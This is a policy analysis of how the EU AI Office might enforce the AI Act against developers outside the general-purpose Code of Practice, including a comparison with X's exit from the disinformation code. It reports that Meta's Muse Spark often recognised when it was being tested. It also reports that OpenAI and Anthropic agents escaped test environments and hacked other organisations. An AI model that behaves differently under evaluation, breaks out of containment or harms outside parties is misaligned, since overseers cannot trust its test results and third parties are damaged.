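A non-signatory can argue from the wording of the Act that it may do somewhat less than the Code sets out, as long as it does everything Article 55 requires. Article 55(2) requires only "adequate" means of compliance, whereas Article 41 requires a provider that departs from common specifications to justify a solution "at least equivalent" to them. The legislators could have required equivalence in Article 55(2) as well, but they used a different word.

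In the Commission's defence, it offered the gap analysis only as an example, and a company may argue directly from Article 55 without mentioning the Code. Few companies will want to, because the AI Office has to compare their measures with something, and a company that offers no comparison will probably get more questions.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the AI Office does when it finds a gap. It can keep the exercise fair by adding a column for what the Act itself requires. It would then ask about any difference from the Code but treat only a shortfall against the Act as a breach. A company that did excellent testing entirely in-house might differ from the Code and still comply with the Act. The AI Office has made no public decision accepting or rejecting an alternative, so outsiders don't know whether it makes this distinction. Until it does so publicly, cautious lawyers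 will advise clients to treat the Code as the minimum.

### What Meta has published instead

Anything Meta has sent to the AI Office is confidential, and Meta doesn't appear to have published a gap analysis. An outsider could attempt part of one from Meta's public safety documents. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, did something similar for a single measure. It set out the external testing of models from eight developers, including Meta's Llama 4, next to the relevant passages of the Code.

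Meta updated its safety framework in April 2026 and promised in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* to publish safety and preparedness reports. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, focuses on catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Signatories to the Code must also consider radiological and nuclear risks and "harmful manipulation", which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

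Manipulation is the more serious gap for a company that owns Facebook and Instagram. The Act doesn't list the risks a provider must assess, so leaving one out of a framework isn't automatically a breach. But Meta would have to show that it had considered manipulation and either ruled it out or dealt with it elsewhere. It might offer the risk assessments it already carries out for its platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Those would help only if they covered the model as well as the services built on it.

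Meta seems closer to the Code on external evaluation. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes a finding by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo had observed, meaning that it often recognised when it was being tested. A model that does this may behave better in testing than in use. Meta followed up and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Publishing an awkward finding from an outside tester achieves much of what Appendix 3.5 is meant to achieve. The AI Office would still need to ask how much time and access Apollo had, and whether anyone outside Meta tested for chemical, biological or cyber risks.

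Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a later version with stronger reasoning, relies on a targeted subset of the earlier tests. The Code allows some of this, because signatories needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Meta would find it harder to claim the Code's broader exemption for "similarly safe" models, which generally requires benchmark scores no higher than the older model's. To justify skipping the other tests, Meta would need to explain why better reasoning could not have changed their results. The next release let outside developers connect the model to their own tools, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* returns to the framework's catastrophic risk areas.

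Publishing the weights of its leading models would not exempt Meta from any of these obligations. The decision on weights determines what a company owes under the Act only for models without systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Yet a month later, when Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, in October 2026, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that the decision would determine what Meta owed. Even for smaller models, the Commission doesn't accept a licence as open source if it restricts use above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences did.

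Meta had accepted the separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content by the start of August 2026 (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). So it presumably objected to the content or cost of the Code for general-purpose models, rather than to EU codes in general. That makes it more plausible that a revision could bring Meta in, or drive a current signatory out.

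### xAI's single chapter

xAI is a signatory for safety and an outsider for everything else. The European Commission notes beside its name that it must use alternative adequate means for transparency and copyright. Developers had asked to be able to choose among the chapters, and many in the creative industries feared that companies would drop the one on copyright, according to PYMNTS. So far only xAI has.

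xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025, about three weeks after announcing that it would sign. One of its conditions for release was that a model should lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it appears to believe. xAI set this low bar as a signatory, and Meta's public evidence on Muse Spark compares well with it, so a regulator shouldn't use a signature to measure how safe a company's practices are.

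Much less is public about how xAI meets its other duties. Its most visible recent step, watermarking, concerns a different part of the Act. The Chinese news outlet IT之家 reported in *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026) that the company, now called SpaceXAI, would add invisible watermarks to text from its Grok models from 7 November 2026 in response to the AI Act. Watermarks help people recognise AI-generated text, but they are not evidence that xAI has a copyright policy or keeps adequate technical documentation.

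A substitute for the copyright chapter could fail over a detail as small as whether the company names its web crawlers. As Uuk notes, signatories commit to publishing information for rightsholders on which crawlers they use and how these treat robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers may not collect. xAI doesn't have to follow that measure, but it must still respect rightsholders' reservations. A publisher that doesn't know a crawler's name can use robots.txt to keep it out only by blocking every crawler the file doesn't name, which may include search engines the publisher wants. If xAI didn't disclose its crawlers' names, it would need to give publishers some other workable way to opt out.

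### What codes of conduct under the GDPR suggest

Data protection has a longer record of using codes of conduct as one of several ways to show compliance. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and encourages trade associations to write such codes. Under Article 40, a national data protection authority approves each code. If the code covers several countries, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, gives an opinion first.

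Adherence gives a company about the same benefit as signing the AI Code. The company can cite it as one element in demonstrating compliance, but it creates no presumption of conformity. Under Article 83(2)(j), an authority must also take adherence into account when deciding whether to fine the company and how much.

Unlike the AI Code, the GDPR has a procedure for dealing with members that break a code of conduct. Under Article 41, the authority accredits an independent body to monitor the code. When a member breaks the code, this body must take appropriate action, which can include suspending or excluding the member, and must tell the authority what it did and why. Both the monitor and the regulator therefore oversee a company that stays in the code but quietly stops following it, whereas under the AI Code the AI Office has to do both jobs itself.

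The EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which the Belgian data protection authority approved in 2021, covers companies that process personal data for their customers in the cloud. SCOPE Europe monitors compliance. Companies commit particular services to the code, and each service receives one of three levels of compliance mark, depending on how far independent certificates and audits support the company's claim to comply. Google and Microsoft have committed services. Amazon's cloud business has used a competing code from the cloud trade association CISPE, which the French data protection authority approved the same year.

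Few companies have joined GDPR codes. By 2024 the authorities had approved only about three codes for use across several countries, two for cloud services and one for companies that support clinical research. They had approved a larger number of national codes. The EU Cloud Code has dozens of members in a market with thousands of suppliers.

A cloud company that left would lose little besides its compliance mark. Customers could still ask for a security certificate such as ISO 27001 or carry out an audit, and the GDPR requires a contract on data processing in any case. Data protection authorities also supervise so many companies that one more outside a code would attract little attention. In the exit condition, the other route costs little and leaving adds almost no enforcement cost, so the company stays mainly if the mark helps it to sell.

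Leaving the AI Code is more burdensome at present because the AI Office supervises only a small number of frontier developers and has told non-signatories to expect extra questions, and because frontier safety has no certificate with standing comparable to ISO 27001. Both conditions could weaken as standards appear and outside auditors gain experience. The AI Office's decisions will also make leaving easier, because the next company to leave can copy any substitute the office has accepted. If the office accepts a poor substitute to settle quickly, it will struggle to refuse the same substitute from other companies.

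## Choose the enforcement response

If the AI Office finds a developer's substitute for the Code inadequate, it has to decide how strong its response should be. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model, require changes, restrict or recall the model, and fine the company. The EU postponed its main rules on high-risk AI systems that summer but kept this date, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Leaving the Code breaks no law, so the Office has to base every step on a duty in the Act.

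### From a conversation to a fine

Suppose the invented developer leaves the Code on 1 December 2026, then tells the AI Office it will rely on the brief outside test for Model C, in which a consultancy spends five days testing the public product.

The AI Office would begin by talking to the developer. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical compliance dialogues are the Office's first choice, with formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough. Dialogue is quick and can happen before release, while the developer can still change its plans. The Office would explain why that test is inadequate and point to the checked in-house testing as an acceptable substitute. This should settle most disputes over a substitute, but a company can give vague answers or stop replying without immediate consequences.

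If the developer releases Model C anyway, the AI Office can send an information request under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The developer risks a fine if it ignores the request or gives a misleading answer. A request makes sense when the Office has suspicions it can't yet prove. Here it would ask for the consultancy's contract and full results, and for the record of who decided Model C was safe to release.

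Documents may not show what Model C can do for an attacker. Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, formally alerts it to a systemic risk. The Office can appoint outside experts to do the work and demand access through an API (a connection for other software) or other technical means, including source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). An evaluation is the best evidence a regulator can get, but it takes skilled people away from other work for weeks.

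Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to fix its documentation or copyright policy whenever that is necessary and appropriate. It can make a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission therefore can't order new safeguards for Model C based only on an unsatisfactory letter.

Before requiring anything, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often end a case by promising to change their behaviour. This power may be the most useful one against a developer that has left the Code, because a company that found the whole Code too burdensome might accept two or three measures that suit its model, and these would bind it more tightly than the Code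 did.

Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. These measures are for a danger that nobody can reduce while the model remains on sale, for instance if Model C gave real help to people attacking hospitals and the developer had no working safeguard. Otherwise, they would do more harm than good, because European businesses would suddenly lose the products they had built on Model C. Recalling a model with public weights would also achieve little, because people would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

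Fines under Article 101 usually come last, but the Commission can impose one for any intentional or negligent breach without taking the earlier steps. A fine fits best where the harm is already done, or where the company has profited from the breach or misled the AI Office, since an order about future conduct would leave the company better off for having broken the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

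The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5m, for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model. This seems to confuse Article 101 with Article 99, which sets that lower maximum for misleading national authorities. Article 101 has the same maximum for every violation it covers, so a false answer about Model C could in principle bring as large a fine as an unsafe release.

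### How commitments under the Code affect a fine

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how serious a breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made in a code of practice. It doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine, though the Commission's guidelines count in the provider's favour any it has already carried out.

A company that leaves partway through a breach is a harder case. If the developer's testing fell short from September 2026 to March 2027, the sensible approach would be to credit what it did under the Code until it left on 1 December and give no credit for the months after. No decision has tested this. A company that has left can still earn credit by offering binding commitments under Article 93, because Article 101 also takes those into account.

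A signatory that broke its commitments should lose the reduction and pay what a non-signatory would have paid. If it had to pay more, having signed would be a liability, and lawyers advising signatories would notice this.

### The draft rules of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft procedural rules that concern AI systems (the finished products) and do not cover fines for model providers. The Commission gained direct authority over AI systems in July. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that this authority covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A developer's own chatbot falls into the first group, and an assistant inside Facebook into the second.

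Under the draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies could inspect the evidence against them only through outside advisers. The comment period closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

None of this governs a fine over Model C itself, for which Article 101 calls for separate procedural rules. But the invented developer presumably sells a chatbot built on Model C, so it could face separate cases about the model and the product. In the product case, the Commission can also carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties until the company complies. The developer would face these powers whether or not it stayed in the Code, so they aren't a consequence of leaving.

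### What the invented developer would expect to pay

The ceiling for the invented developer is 3% of €40bn, or €1.2bn. A first fine would probably be a good deal lower. Take €300m, a quarter of the ceiling, and suppose that leaving the Code raises the yearly chance of such a fine from 2% to 7%. The added expected cost is

> 0.05 × €300m = €15m a year

Leaving saves the developer €20m a year, so it is still €5m a year ahead after the added cost of fines. It will leave unless it expects the damage to its reputation to cost more than that. A rise of five percentage points in the annual probability of a fine means one extra fine every twenty years on average. The table shows how the added cost changes with the probability and size of the fine.

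| Rise in the yearly chance of a fine | Fine of €100m | Fine of €300m | Fine of €1.2bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | €1m | €3m | €12m |
| 2 points | €2m | €6m | €24m |
| 5 points | €5m | €15m | €60m |
| 10 points | €10m | €30m | €120m |
| Rise that cancels the €20m saving | 20 points | 6.7 points | 1.7 points |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has data to replace them, because the Commission hasn't yet fined a provider over a general-purpose model. The developer's managers would also be guessing, probably from how the AI Office had treated other companies, so its first few cases will influence this term more than the wording of Article 101 does.

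The reduced fine for signatories gives developers little reason to stay in the Code if fines are unlikely. If keeping to the Code cut a €300m fine by a fifth, a signatory with a 2% chance of being fined each year would expect to pay €4.8m a year instead of €6m. The reduction would therefore add only €1.2m a year to the expected cost of leaving. A regulator that wants developers to stay would do better to make sure it notices breaches by non-signatories.

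The calculation should also include market restrictions. The developer earns about €670m a month in the EU, so each percentage point increase in the yearly chance of a one-month suspension adds €6.7m in expected lost sales. The loss in profit would be smaller, although customers who switched during the month might not return.

### The first information requests

The AI Office used its new powers within about three weeks of gaining them. Mätzler reports that the Office headed its letters of 24 August "Simple request for information" and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than thirty providers had received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

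One of the two sets of questions was about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Only the Code requires external evaluation, so the AI Office seems to be taking at least some of its questions from the Code, even for companies that haven't signed it.

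The other set of requests was about copyright and transparency. TIC's en la Web says the Commission aimed it particularly at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or published no summary of their training data. That is a trade website's account, but it fits with Virkkunen's statement in September that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

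The Commission has not published a list of recipients. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in an October interview and mentioned several Chinese companies without identifying them. Meta probably received a request, though this has not been publicly confirmed. The Commission has promised more requests for companies outside the Code, and Meta is the largest of them. The public list of signatories had only 22 names in September, so at least nine of the thirty-odd recipients were outside the Code, unless some signatories had asked to stay off the list.

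### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but Constantin, drawing on Euronews, writes that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November it had asked for more. Uuk lists questions about how many incidents there were, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

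Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So by early December the Commission had not publicly gone beyond Article 91 requests, although *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) had already called this an investigation in October.

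The AI Office has closely followed the order of steps it set out, but it may not be moving fast enough. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter to EU leaders, the policy group Pour Demain and others asked the Commission to follow its requests with the remaining steps, up to fines and removal from the market.

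### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

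The Commission's best argument is that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. That wording would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's press release on the start of enforcement, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, also lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks providers must address. If the model under test was an updated version of one already on sale, the Commission could add that its guidelines treat the two as one model with one lifecycle.

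The lawyers' position is stronger for a completely new model that nobody outside the company has used. Article 55 applies to providers, and a company becomes the provider of a particular model by putting it on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission might argue that a test became real-world testing when the agents reached other people's computers. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data outside the laboratory, and nobody meant the agents to get out.

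The Commission seems likely to win if the models were versions of released products, and could well lose if they weren't. The exemption's scope also affects how much a developer gains by leaving the Code. Signatories agree to assess and secure their models throughout development. If the exemption is as broad as the lawyers say, part of that commitment has no equivalent in the Act, and leaving the Code would open a second gap besides the one for models released before August 2025.

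### Whether signing lowers the risk of enforcement

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies the Commission is reportedly about to investigate, both signed the Code. A developer thinking of leaving might conclude that signing offers no protection, or even that signatories supply the evidence against themselves.

The cases don't support such a strong conclusion. Both companies publicly disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations, and any regulator would have asked questions after that, whether or not the companies had signed the Code. With only two cases, and no similar incident at a large developer outside the Code, nobody can separate the effect of signing from the effect of the incidents.

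Signing probably helps in quieter times, as the Commission has promised. The providers that the Commission left out of its first round of requests may well have been signatories, though it didn't say so. The benefit shrinks after a serious incident. OpenAI and Anthropic had cooperated but still received formal requests when the AI Office found their documents inadequate.

The concern about evidence has some merit. A signatory's framework describes how the company contains a model during testing, and an investigator can compare that description with what happened. A non-signatory may never have given the AI Office its equivalent document. Signing therefore probably lowers the risk for a company that expects to comply with the Act, but a company that expects to breach it may lower its risk by staying out, because the breach would be harder to detect. A regulator should worry about companies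 that expect to breach the Act, because the exit condition gives them the most reason to leave.

### How much the AI Office can take on

In reply to a parliamentary question, Virkkunen said the AI Office had over 140 staff, with more than 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the evaluation unit just before the powers took effect (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On either count, the team has barely more than one person for each company that received a request.

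The Office has grown more slowly than planned. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160. It also had no head of safety or lead scientific adviser at the time. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, and the Commission has advertised 40 new posts in two of the Office's units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

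According to Christoph, a Pour Demain study found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. That is more than the roughly 140 people Virkkunen counted in the entire AI Office, which also handles many other parts of the Act.

In the meantime, the AI Office's safety unit could probably evaluate one developer that had left the Code, but not every leading model. As a rough estimate, assume that testing a model for one risk takes five people 20 business days, the period the Code gives outside evaluators for most risks. Testing for all four risks that the Code specifies would then take 400 person-days, or about 5% of what 40 people do in a year. If a second or third developer left in the same year, the office would have to choose which to evaluate.

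Outside experts help somewhat. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and it held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*). But few people can evaluate a frontier model, and they tend to know one another. Panel members Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald both helped write the Code's safety chapter. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark for Meta. A company that left because it disliked the safety chapter could fairly object to being judged by someone who helped write it, so the AI Office should pick other evaluators for that case.

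Handling tip-offs takes fewer resources than running evaluations. The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers at AI companies and for businesses that build on other companies' models. These channels matter most when a developer has left the Code and no longer sends regular reports. A related weakness, according to the open letter, is that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

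### Errors to avoid

Punishing a company for leaving is the most tempting mistake for the AI Office. A fine or order based on the withdrawal would probably fail in court. It would also discourage other companies from signing, since few will join a voluntary scheme if leaving it brings a penalty. The office can legitimately ask the company more questions, because it knows less about the company once the reports stop. But it should drop any question it wouldn't also ask a developer that had never signed and about which it knew equally little.

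A regulator anxious to avoid that charge may wait too long. The invented developer could release Model C within months of leaving, and its customers would soon depend on it. A delayed fine also deters less. If the developer expects to pay three years after the breach and discounts future costs at 10% a year, a €300m fine is worth about €225m today, and the added expected cost of leaving falls from €15m to about €11m. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act applying to it, but took two more years to fine the company. The AI Office should open a dialogue within days of an exit and send a formal request within a month or two if the answers lack detail. It can do both long before it has enough evidence for a fine.

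Treating signatories more harshly than the company that left would damage the Code more than any other enforcement error. This could happen unintentionally, because investigators work with the documents they have, and most of those come from signatories. Suppose that, as a result, a signatory faced an 8% yearly chance of a €300m fine and a leaver only 5%. Leaving would then reduce the hypothetical developer's expected fines by €9m a year, and its gain from leaving would rise from €20m to €29m before counting any loss of reputation.

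To prevent this, the AI Office can ask a developer that leaves the Code for the documents it would have submitted as a signatory, on roughly the same dates. The Office can also limit its cases against signatories to breaches of the Act, because it could never bring a case against an outsider for departing from the Code alone. If it opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, other signatories will want to know what it has been asking Meta.

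## Compare the case with platforms that left the EU disinformation code

Twitter, now called X, withdrew from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023. In December 2025, the Commission fined it €120m for breaking three duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The fine was not a penalty for leaving the code, since X would have owed the same duties as a signatory.

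A regulator may learn more about how AI developers would behave from the platforms that stayed in the code than from those that left. Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok all remained signatories but, in early 2025, dropped almost a third of the commitments they had made.

### Twitter's exit

The disinformation code began in 2018 as self-regulation, and a stronger version followed in 2022. It includes measures to cut off advertising money from disinformation, disclose who pays for political adverts, and work with fact-checkers and researchers. Signatories had to send regular progress reports with figures on, for instance, the political adverts they had accepted or rejected, according to Cyprus Mail's *Twitter cannot hide from EU rules after exit from code* (2023).

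Twitter signed the code before Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022. Early the next year it was the only major platform that failed to send a complete report, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023). Its report was short of data and made no commitment to support fact-checkers. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, studied the first reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter and found that the platforms had only partly complied, with some figures missing, incomplete or unreliable.

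Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, announced Twitter's exit on 26 May 2023. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote, adding that fighting disinformation would become a legal duty under the DSA on 25 August. For Twitter, the date was 28 August, four months after the Commission notified the company that it was a "very large online platform", meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Twitter was therefore outside the code for three months before the DSA's duties for the largest platforms applied to it. A developer that left the AI Code now would have a similar gap for its older models, lasting until August 2027.

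The Commission acted quickly once the duties applied. Eight days after X missed the deadline for its first risk assessment, the Commission sent it questions about risks to elections and public debate, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). It sent a formal information request covering ten articles of the DSA on 12 October and opened formal proceedings on 18 December, less than seven months after X left the code. The Commission sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined it seventeen months later.

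Leaving the code may have led the Commission to investigate X sooner, but the Commission would have asked about the missing risk assessment anyway. In April 2024 it also opened proceedings against Meta, which had stayed in the code.

### What the fine was for

The Commission imposed a separate fine for each of three breaches.

| Duty in the DSA | What the Commission found | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25(1), no deceptive design | X weakened the checks behind its "verified" status but kept the design that users associated with them | €45m |
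| Article 39, a public record of adverts | The search tool was unreliable and hard to search, and other software couldn't connect to the record | €35m |
| Article 40(12), public data for researchers | X turned down eligible researchers, delayed others and barred them by contract from collecting public data themselves | €40m |

The fines overlap in subject with the code, which also covers advertising and access for researchers. But the European Commission based each fine on an article of the DSA and dated each breach from 28 August 2023, when the duties began, rather than from X's exit from the code in May. It found no aggravating circumstances, so it didn't treat leaving the code as one. It counted the newness of the law in X's favour.

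X's owners don't seem to think the Commission punished them for leaving either. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the court challenge by X's parent company, X.AI Holdings. The company makes eight arguments against the decision and doesn't mention the code in any of them.

The Commission opened four cases against X in December 2023, and this decision settled three. In spring 2026 it was still investigating the fourth, which concerns illegal content and information manipulation. Nobody has yet shown a penalty for leaving the code, but this case is the most likely to produce one because it is closest to the code's subject. A platform that had kept its commitments could cite them as evidence that it was reducing the risk of manipulation, whereas X has to rely on other measures.

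An AI developer might defend itself under Article 55 of the AI Act much as X did. X argued that its duties were vague, that the Commission had given no useful guidance, and that there were no earlier decisions to follow. The Commission replied that companies have to work out their duties under a new law and comply from the first day, and accepted novelty only as a reason for a smaller fine. X also pointed to its independent audit. The Commission answered that it didn't have to accept an audit's conclusions at face value, particularly when the auditor had reached none on the disputed point. A developer that offers the AI Office a favourable outside evaluation should expect a similar reply.

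A fine the size of X's would make leaving more attractive for the invented developer. If leaving the AI Code raises the yearly chance of a fine by five percentage points, a €120m fine adds an expected €6m a year, compared with €15m for the €300m fine assumed earlier. The developer would then be €14m a year ahead before any damage to its reputation. Leaving would have to raise the yearly chance of a fine by almost 17 points to cancel the whole €20m saving. But the developer shouldn't rely on the €120m figure, because the Commission reduced X's fine as the first under a new law and takes a company's size into account so that the fine deters. Outsiders can't simply scale the fine up to a company with €40bn in turnover, because X's turnover is hidden in the decision.

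### After the fine

The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmarks and 90 to fix them. X also had 90 working days to submit a plan for its advertising record and researcher access. If it did not comply, it risked periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised to make its record of adverts faster and more searchable, to give eligible researchers quicker, free access, and to stop forbidding them to collect public data. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient overall, partly because the proposed audit had weaknesses. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan anyway. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry it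 out and must then send the Commission an independent audit.

X will therefore have binding, audited obligations on two subjects covered by the voluntary code, more than three and a half years after leaving it. This may encourage regulators, but the same delay would matter far more for a frontier AI model, because developers usually replace one with a newer model within a year.

TikTok got a more lenient result for a similar problem. On the day it fined X, the Commission closed a case about TikTok's advertising database after the company promised changes, as Chan reported in *EU fines Elon Musk’s X 120 million euros*. TikTok belonged to the code, but its willingness to make changes seems to explain the difference better. A company outside a code can also offer changes.

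X, Musk and X.AI Holdings each appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. The Commission had treated Musk and his companies as a single economic unit and made Musk and X.AI Holdings liable for the fine alongside two X companies. X.AI Holdings argues that the DSA doesn't allow this, and that part of the breach happened before the company existed. If the court accepts the Commission's approach, the Commission may try to count a whole group's turnover when calculating an AI developer's maximum fine under the AI Act, although that law is worded differently from the DSA.

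In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's appeal and accused the Commission of regulatory overreach (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission said it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine. An American AI developer could reasonably expect similar help against a European fine, which would lower its estimate of the enforcement cost. But the department objected to the fine, and X could have sought the same support even if it had stayed in the code.

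### How the DSA treats codes now

Since X left, the EU has strengthened the disinformation code's legal status. Article 45 of the DSA asks the Commission and the Board to encourage codes of conduct. Article 35 lists cooperation through such codes among the ways a very large platform can reduce systemic risks. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks each year whether the platform has kept its commitments under the codes.

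Under Recital 104, in the law's preamble, if a platform declines the Commission's invitation to take part in a code and gives no proper explanation, the Commission can take this into account when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. Under the same recital, taking part doesn't by itself prove compliance.

Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that has signed the code, reads these provisions more strictly in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. It writes that a refusal without a valid explanation may be a violation, and that a platform outside a code must show that its own measures work at least as well. That goes too far, because a recital can help a court interpret a duty but can't create one. Article 35 requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, which is a looser test than matching the code. The same question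 of whether a company's own measures must match the code arises when an AI developer uses alternative adequate means.

None of these provisions affected the disinformation code when Twitter left, because it wasn't yet an Article 45 code. The Commission and the Board endorsed it as one on 13 February 2025, at the signatories' request. Since 1 July 2025 it has been part of what the Commission calls the DSA's co-regulatory framework, with yearly audits, and has served as a benchmark for judging compliance with Article 35.

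A platform leaving today would therefore take a greater legal risk than Twitter did. It would lose a ready-made way to show that it reduces disinformation, and the Commission could hold a poor explanation for leaving against it. The AI Act has no passage like recital 104, so a developer can leave the AI Code without giving a reason.

Staying in the code doesn't protect a platform from enforcement on other risks. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) alleges that Meta neither properly assessed nor effectively reduced the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had kept most of its commitments under the disinformation code the year before. The findings date from 3 December 2026, and Meta can still contest them.

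### The commitments that signatories dropped

The disinformation code lets each signatory choose which measures to commit to, so a company can drop many commitments and remain a signatory. On 22 January 2025, shortly before the code's conversion, the Commission published new lists of the measures the largest platforms had chosen. Democracy Reporting International compared these with the lists from 2022.

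The group counted how many of 132 items each of eleven services had accepted. The items were the code's 128 measures and four commitments that have no separate measures. The totals for each company show how uneven the cuts were.

| Company | Services counted | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 1 | 114 | 72 | −37% |
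| Google | 3 | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | 4 | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| All four | 11 | 845 | 581 | −31% |

The average service cut the number of measures it accepted from about 77 to 53. Acceptances of fact-checking measures fell the most, by 64%, from 73 across the eleven services to 26.

Google dropped every fact-checking measure for Search and YouTube, calling them neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for reducing disinformation there. Microsoft did the same for LinkedIn and Bing. It said the measures were out of proportion to LinkedIn's risks, although LinkedIn's 2024 assessment had rated election-related risks as high and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards. Meta kept nearly all of its fact-checking measures on Facebook and Instagram but said it would keep reviewing them. Two weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme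 in the United States. TikTok kept some measures on the condition that similar services did too.

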